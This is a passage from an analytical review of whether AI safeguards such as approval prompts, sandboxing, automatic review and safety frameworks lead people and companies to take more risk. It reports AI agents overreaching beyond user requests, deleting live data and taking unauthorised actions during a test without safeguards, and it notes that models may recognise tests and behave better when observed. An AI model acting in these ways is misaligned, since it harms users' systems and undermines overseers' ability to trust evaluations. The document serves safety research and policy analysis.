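Research on labels for online content shows that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even if researchers explain how the labelling works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a similar effect when AI-generated images were labelled: people more often believed misleading claims that appeared with unlabelled, human-made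 images. The safeguard therefore made people more vulnerable to a harm it didn't cover, real photographs with false captions.

It is unclear why Nahar and colleagues found no such effect for refusals. One possible reason is that an unlabeled image looks as if someone has checked it, while a refusal for lack of knowledge mainly shows that the system has limits.

### Supervising an AI agent

Approval prompts let researchers record people's decisions as well as their opinions and intentions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated AI agent as it took 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private financial data, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

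One group approved or rejected each of the agent's actions. In another, an AI model reviewed each action. The third group set its own rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when a prompt appeared |
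|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 60% | 40% |
| AI model reviews every action | 54% | 46% |
| User writes rules in advance | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they were then asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

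This could be risk compensation. People who had set up their own protection may have felt that any action that still reached them was probably safe. The "never" rules may also have stopped the actions people most objected to, leaving ones that were easier to approve. But that can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the actions those rules stopped, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved every action. Tiredness is also unlikely to explain it, because the rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11.

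The three designs differed in several ways, and Yan treats the analysis of approvals as exploratory. The experiment also had no group without a safeguard, so it can't show whether any of the designs led people to take more risk than they would have without one. Because the agent was simulated, participants risked none of their own money or data.

People do say they want this kind of control. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands, edit files and send emails. The students trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not get the same reaction, perhaps because the students could check the result themselves. They disliked the agent acting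 without showing a preview, even when they rated the result as successful, and they asked for previews and confirmation prompts.

All 20 students used the same agent and the study measured only their stated trust and preferences, so it can't show how a safeguard changes behaviour. Yan's results suggest that meeting those preferences may not be enough. Participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for four out of five rules and then approved most of the overreach they saw, so people who want a confirmation prompt won't necessarily use the prompt to stop it.

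### A race between two companies

Researchers can't easily assign safeguards to AI companies at random, but they can ask members of the public to play developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Two safe players earn 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round.

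The company that has moved furthest wins a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tie. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development. The table shows what players chose after the first round, and what two players with fixed strategies would earn on average.

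| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always play safe | Points each if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

Even with a maximum risk of 90%, players chose unsafe development more than half the time, although both would have earned far more if both had always played safe. Rivalry helps explain this, because a player who always plays safe against a rival who never does will lose the race and earn only about 5 points on average. Copying an unsafe rival earns slightly more, even at 90%.

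The experiment varied only the players' own risk. No version included a safeguard, but a good one would also lower the risk of each unsafe choice, so the game gives some idea of how players might respond to one. When the maximum risk was 10% instead of 90%, each unsafe choice added 89% less risk, and unsafe choices were 13% more common. By the formula for the offset, the extra unsafe choices cancelled less than 2% of the expected benefit.

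Players in this game were already taking so much risk that they could not have offset much of the benefit of lowering it. Even if they had chosen unsafe development in every round when the risk was lower, they would have cancelled only about a tenth of the benefit. This matches the restraint condition from the models. The result would be less reassuring if unsafe choices also harmed outsiders whom the lower risk did not protect, because that harm would have grown by 13%.

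Even the 13% increase is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% versions, where players behaved almost identically. They added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk, the differences between the 10% version and the others could have been due to chance.

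Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race. The rival's last move was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing unsafe development next (p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risk. Without an adjustment for players' first choices, this association could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The published estimates also imply the opposite pattern after a player's own unsafe choice, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers had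 not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

If the association is real, AI companies that have fallen behind may be the most likely to use a new safeguard as a reason to move faster. But players in this game risked only their own small earnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have taken more risk if strangers had borne the losses.

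## Observation of AI tools in everyday use

Participants in most of these experiments had little to lose. Programmers who use AI agents at work risk their own files and their employers' systems, and the companies that make the agents keep detailed records of how people use them. Coding agents are therefore the best place to see whether people hand over more work when an AI system has more safeguards.

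The records provide evidence on three things that can change independently: how much work people delegate to the agent, how closely they check what it does, and how much harm results. A safeguard can lead people to delegate more and check less while harm still falls, so neither change by itself shows that people have offset the safeguard's benefit.

Safeguards other than approval prompts also affect how much a person supervises a coding agent. Isolation, also called sandboxing, confines the agent to certain files and usually cuts off its internet access, so it can work within those limits without asking. In automatic review, a second AI model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Users can also turn off the prompts and let the agent do anything.

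### Automatic approval rises with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with AI agents, including the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

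Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step, as new users do, to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the extra interruptions don't show that experienced users check as much as before. Users who are prompted for every action can stop one by rejecting it. Without prompts, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some interruptions merely replace rejections. Others have little to do with danger; in 7% of cases, for example, people interrupted because they had already got enough help.

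The comparison also mixes different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to take risks from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people gradually finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

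New safeguards probably explain little of why users stopped approving actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic review on 24 March, after the study came out. Isolation was already available, but the study doesn't distinguish users who had it from those who didn't. Many users therefore gave up the protection of approving actions for reasons other than a new safeguard.

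### What isolation and automatic review change

Isolation reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that isolated agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40% less often than unisolated ones. GitHub Copilot also approves actions automatically inside an isolated environment, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

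OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in an isolated environment, and a second AI model reviews actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the isolated environment and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The second model reviewed them instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

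These figures describe the software more than its users, because a system designed to ask less often will do so even if users are as careful as before. Risk compensation would show up in what people do next, such as giving the agent more dangerous tasks, running several agents at once or no longer reading the finished code.

The most direct evidence that safeguards increase delegation is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. But the survey did not record what permissions respondents actually granted,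 and it is sensible to grant more where an agent can do less damage.

Anthropic describes a similar change in *How we contain Claude across products*. The company says that a year earlier it would have refused to give its AI enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. It also says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. This is a clear case of a developer delegating more partly because it feels better protected, although it also wanted the extra productivity.

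*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave their AI agents in 11 kinds of work and which safeguards they used. Across 110 combinations of activity and safeguard, it found no significant association between using a safeguard and the autonomy developers gave their agents. This could hide a real effect if cautious developers use more safeguards and also delegate less.

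Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability and 59% mentioned limited, visible or reversible actions. Better safeguards may therefore increase delegation in future, although the survey found no link between delegation and the safeguards already in use.

Among business customers, users of automatic review produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. But the difference may arise because the most productive programmers switched first. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on several plans while leaving it optional for large organisations. Comparing how delegation changed in these two groups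 around that date would be much more informative, because the result would depend less on who chose the setting.

### Other reasons for handing over more

People may delegate more because AI models have improved. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users may check an agent less often because they correctly judge that it has become less risky, even if no safeguard has been added.

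Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models fully explained this increase in delegation, it should have jumped with each new release. The smooth growth is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. The growth was confined to extreme cases, since the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

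Better models also complicate the finding about experience. A person's 750th session comes later than their tenth, so they are likely to be using a newer model by then. Anthropic's comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of newer models.

People learn which tasks an agent can handle by using it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they supervised less after an agent had performed reliably several times. They may have judged the agent correctly or become overconfident, as drivers of partly automated cars may do. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether people miss more mistakes when they supervise less.

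Fatigue from permission prompts would increase automatic approval even if people thought the agent as dangerous as ever, so approving actions automatically just to avoid the prompts isn't risk compensation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn off all prompts and accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything.

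When a safeguard removes most of the prompts, people should read the remaining ones more carefully if fatigue was the problem, but may read them less carefully if they feel protected. Yan's experiment fits the second explanation better, since people who had written their own rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of the overreach in them.

Differences between people are another explanation. Wu and colleagues calculated that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between kinds of work for 2.1%. Some developers give agents a lot of freedom whatever they are working on, and the same disposition may lead them to choose bolder settings.

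The survey also suggests that perceived danger has limited influence on approvals. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. If developers responded strongly to perceived risk, those who knew of a problem should have been less likely to approve actions this way, unless some of them learned of the problems through their own careless approvals.

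### How closely people check

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users may also reject plans for reasons besides danger, such as preferring another design.

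Anthropic has stronger evidence from a test with 1,053 paid professionals, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 people (13.6%) refused it, while automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

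Fatigue would produce that decline, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic sells the product, and longer tasks mean more use of it, so the company benefits from showing that automatic review is safe.

Developers who approve an agent's actions without close review can still review its code carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

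Code review is also under pressure. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the main code) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| What changed | Earlier | April 2026 or end of study |
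|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed automatically | About 19% | About 84% |

A smaller share of the code got human review, but people reviewed more code in total. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so by a rough calculation human reviewers looked at about 2.4 times as many as before, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. This looks more like overload than false confidence. The company may have introduced automatic review because people couldn't keep up, and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also support that direction of cause. But reviewers may then have relaxed further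 because they knew the code had been reviewed automatically, and the study can't separate this effect from overload.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) within the same GitHub projects. Most of those written by AI got no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces.

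Review comments per line of code also fell. By June 2026 they were at 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46% for other work. Trust in AI can't easily explain the decline in other work, unless much of that code was also written with AI but not identifiable as such. Having too much code to review could explain both declines, because reviewers would give all of it less attention.

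### Reverted code and other signs of harm

Less checking matters most if it leads to more harm, which is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. He and colleagues counted reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all the company's code changes. That share should have risen if weaker review had let in many more faults.

Reverts per developer rose by 40% and pull requests per developer by 80%, according to estimates by He and colleagues. Each change was therefore about a fifth less likely to be a revert. If reverts measured harm perfectly, the work would have become safer per change but more harmful overall.

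Reverts measure faults only very indirectly, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people who check less may notice less. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. A leaked password or a deleted database may leave no revert, and code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues also found that programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out other harms.

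To measure harm more directly, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade how serious any damage was. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show that automatic review more than halves harm. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of every 1,000 with automatic review. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions per 1,000 and about 7 automatic ones, so it would be slightly more common with automatic review. If the systems instead flag a smaller share of automatic sessions than manual ones, the figures could understate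 the benefit of automatic review. Users also choose their own settings, and may use different ones for different tasks.

Reports of problems are also weak evidence of risk unless we know how common the practice involved is. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of 290 reports about agents and files (28%) involved users who had approved everything in advance. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The two figures cover different tools and periods, but they show that a large number of reports doesn't prove an unusually high risk.

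### When less supervision is a benefit

Answering approval prompts takes time, so removing unnecessary ones is a benefit and often the main purpose of a new safeguard. The effect on safety depends on how well people were checking before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls automatic review a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

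The table shows the difference, using the break-even calculation from the opening section and assuming that users rely entirely on automatic review once they have it. The review missed 11% of dangerous commands in the test with paid professionals and 17% in an earlier set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The last two columns give the break-even point as a multiple of the earlier number of actions.

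| How the user checked before | Dangerous actions let through before | Break-even if review misses 11% | Break-even if review misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| Like the paid testers | 86% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| Carefully, catching 95% | 5% | 0.45 times | 0.29 times |

A user who checked like the paid testers could delegate several times as much work before losing the whole benefit. If the 25% rise in pull requests meant 25% more actions, and automatic review caused all of it, the extra actions would offset about 4% of the benefit at the lower miss rate. The careful user would have to delegate less than half as much as before to stay equally safe. The added harm for that user isn't risk compensation, because a weaker check has replaced a stronger one and harm would rise even if the user changed nothing else.

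These calculations cover only the harm that automatic review is meant to stop, such as destructive commands and leaked data. They don't cover subtle errors in the code. Isolation doesn't prevent those errors, because the agent can write faulty code without leaving its permitted folder. Someone who stops approving each command inside an isolated environment is using the safeguard as intended. If they also stop reading the code because the agent is isolated, that is an offset, and the errors they miss may reach customers long after the session ends.

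Some users reserve their own checks for the harms that matter most. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a programmer named Kai who uses automatic review for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he checks its work himself each time. Kai is a single customer whom Anthropic chose to feature, but his habits show that a person can delegate much more without relaxing every check.

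## Company records of safeguards, evaluations and releases

AI companies decide how powerful a model to release, when, and to whom. They publish some of their reasons in safety frameworks, which set conditions for release in advance, and in system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Reporters and employees have also described models that the companies kept back.

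### How the frameworks tie releases to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any area, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have such safeguards during development. According to The Decoder, staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and approval for release is based on these reports. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

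Under this rule, a new safeguard can determine whether OpenAI releases a powerful model or withholds it. The company has stated in advance that more protection will allow it to make a bolder choice, unlike drivers who undermine the purpose of better brakes by speeding up.

It is less clear how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the 2025 update, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A loose standard makes it easier for a developer to believe in a safeguard that doesn't work, which led to the worst outcome in Trammell's model.

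Anthropic's framework used to set stricter conditions for training and deploying models. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

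Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table shows the four thresholds and part of Anthropic's own plan for each.

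| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Content filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, security controls |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model that can replace the few experts a well-funded team would need | At least the same protections, applied to more kinds of use |
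| Sabotage by AI | Widely trusted AI that could plausibly sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Public reports on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Better security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, outside review |

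Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

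The change could reduce risk compensation without making releases safer. When a missing safeguard blocks a release, developing that safeguard can allow a powerful model to be released at once. Under the current policy, Anthropic could release a model without meeting its own recommendations for the industry, so a new safeguard may make less difference to whether a model is released. A model released without meeting those recommendations would have weaker protection.

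The policy also makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its competitors are. Anthropic promises to delay if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but leaves that decision to its own judgement.

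### When a bolder release is an offset

If a company would have released the same model without the safeguard, any extra risk it takes because of the safeguard, such as giving the model access to more systems, offsets at least some of the safeguard's benefit. If it would have withheld the model, the question is whether the release does more good than harm.

Many real cases are probably in between. Suppose that a company would give an unprotected model to only 1,000 vetted users, but would admit a million once it had a filter that stops 95% of harmful uses. By the formula in the opening section, the harm that the filter covers exceeds its original level once there are more than 20 times as many users. With 1,000 times as many, that harm rises 50-fold, even if the new users are no more dangerous than the vetted ones. Harm that the filter doesn't cover rises 1,000-fold. But the benefits also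 reach 1,000 times as many people, so the wider release could still be worthwhile if the original harm was tiny.

The trade is sound only if the safeguard works about as well as the company believes and the company counts the harms the safeguard doesn't cover. The frameworks help little with those harms because they deal only with the most severe risks. OpenAI's covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this leaves out dangers nobody has named or can measure. Anthropic's policy is also limited to catastrophic risks, and the company deals with others elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. Fraud or bad medical advice could therefore grow in proportion to a model's use without affecting whether the model passes the frameworks' thresholds.

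Anthropic's policy weighs risks against benefits to the world, which is the right comparison in principle. But the two people who make the final determination work for Anthropic, which earns the revenue, while most of the people whom a misjudgement would harm have no part in the decision.

### Three Claude Fable releases

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its most powerful public model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards.

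| Release in 2026 | A main finding from Anthropic's tests | Who got Fable | Who got Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5, June | Little misaligned behaviour, about as much as in the earlier Opus 4.8 | General users | A small group |
| Version 5.1, September | Past the threshold for known biological weapons but below the one for new weapons, "with some uncertainty" | General users | Vetted users |
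| Version 5.2, November | Still below the threshold for new weapons | All users | Organisations that apply and pass a check |

At the June launch, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". If a request looked risky, an older model answered it instead. The company also reported that, in its automated tests, the new model rarely deceived people or cooperated with misuse. Those tests measured how the model tended to behave, whereas the safeguards were meant to limit what a malicious person could do with it.

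Speed helps a company in a race, and Anthropic named it here as one purpose of the safeguards. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the company would have released the model on the same day without them.

Anthropic then relaxed the safeguard in August, cutting the number of biology requests that Fable blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, but it still blocked work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

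The 85% cut in blocked requests doesn't show how much protection changed, because that depends on how many of the newly allowed requests are dangerous. Of every 1,000 requests that Fable used to block, 850 would now go through. If all 850 were harmless, the change helped many biologists without reducing safety. If 1% were dangerous, Fable would answer eight or nine dangerous requests that it would previously have blocked.

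The change is weak evidence of risk compensation because Anthropic's stated reason was the filter's burden on legitimate users. It would be stronger evidence if the company had decided that another protection, such as account monitoring, made the filter less necessary.

The September model was the first of the three with a result on biological weapons in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 concluded that the model could help people make known weapons but probably couldn't replace the experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic kept the safeguards on Fable and limited Mythos to vetted users. It used the evaluation to determine how much protection the model needed and the filters to provide it.

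In its announcement of the November release, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations that do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos through two programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

The new version was also cheaper than its predecessor and produced text up to 30% faster. Both changes should lead people to use it more, which would increase the harm that the safeguards don't cover. However, the announcement doesn't suggest that Anthropic lowered the price because the model had become safer.

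Anthropic also widened access to the less protected version, from a small group in June to any organisation that could pass its checks in November, while the model became more capable. This would be consistent with risk compensation if confidence in the checks had grown. But companies often start with a few customers and add more once they know how to serve them, and the checks may have improved enough to justify the wider access.

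### OpenAI's Astra and a pause that Anthropic didn't think it needed

An evaluation led OpenAI to be more cautious that same summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company introduced new safety practices after tests of its upcoming model, Astra, indicated potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if a model's abilities outpaced work on safety. If Astra had reached the framework's Critical level, OpenAI would have needed safeguards even to continue developing it.

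OpenAI has since released versions of Astra. The release followed a worrying result and then extra measures, as the framework would lead one to expect. The measures may have reduced the risk enough to justify a release that OpenAI had been right to delay, or they may have made the company comfortable with a risk that was still too high. An outsider would need to know how well the measures worked to tell which explanation is correct.

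In the same month, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This made the safeguards an explicit reason to continue development. That reasoning may be justified, since safeguards are meant to make an activity safe enough to continue. But it also means that if the company is wrong about the safeguards, its decision not to pause could be wrong too.

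About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements are consistent, because a company can pause training when its rules don't require it. But anyone who read only the August statement would have misjudged how cautious Anthropic was being.

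The incidents may be a small example of one protection leading to the removal of another. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test. There is a good reason to do this, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack. The testers were presumably also relying on the test environment to keep any attack from reaching real systems. In one of the incidents, an outside company's test environment was set up wrongly, so neither protection worked as intended.

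### What a passed evaluation changes

Students who believed that COVID-19 testing protected them went to more risky events. Similarly, a developer may release a model more widely after it passes an evaluation. Passing doesn't make the model safer, so the wider release is reasonable only if the evaluation result is trustworthy.

The size of the justified change in belief depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold, and that the test detects half of the models that have crossed it and never raises a false alarm. After a pass, the chance should fall to

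0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%.

If the test detects only one dangerous model in ten, a pass should lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 9%. A developer who treats a pass as proof of safety makes a large mistake in both cases, but a much larger one in the second.

The judgement that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher biology threshold shows how hard it is to assess the tests behind such judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, in a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders assessed their reports.

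Some results suggest a large increase in the model's usefulness. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Other results suggest clear limits. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. Anthropic found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were and often cited research only superficially related to the problem.

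The feasibility scores are the most relevant of these, because the threshold concerns a model that could replace a leading specialist from the design of a weapon to its use. Saving two weeks of reading helps a weapons project but doesn't complete it. The time savings are also the least reliable figures, because nobody did the work without the model, so graders and participants had to guess how long it would have taken.

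Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, but he objects to the method. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic decides each time whether the increase is enough to matter, but it hasn't made clear what score would be enough. At some point a model will overcome the weaknesses that have held its predecessors back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

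His doubt matters more for a series of releases than for a single one. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of being the first to cross the threshold, and the test would miss the crossing half the time. The chance of an undetected crossing is then 2.5% for one model and about 20% over ten. A long run of correct passes would also have given the company more and more reason to trust the test, much as a month of uneventful driving did for people with partial automation.

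Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The limitations it lists include the possibility that a model's abilities or tendencies change suddenly as it grows, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. An AI model that behaves well because it has recognised a test would produce the kind of reassurance that does the most harm in Trammell's model.

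Mowshowitz also disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress in what AI can do. The estimate may not measure the same thing, since doubling researchers' productivity might not double that progress, as Anthropic warns in its policy. Still, the estimate is close enough to the threshold that reasonable people could disagree about whether it has been crossed.

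That decision affects how much caution the policy requires. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed the automated-research threshold, it would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covered the model, and it would have to delay if it were clearly ahead of its rivals. Anthropic (2026) said in a February note on an earlier version of the threshold that ruling out that a model had crossed it required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A company with strong reasons to continue therefore has to make a subjective judgement about whether its own rules require it to slow down.

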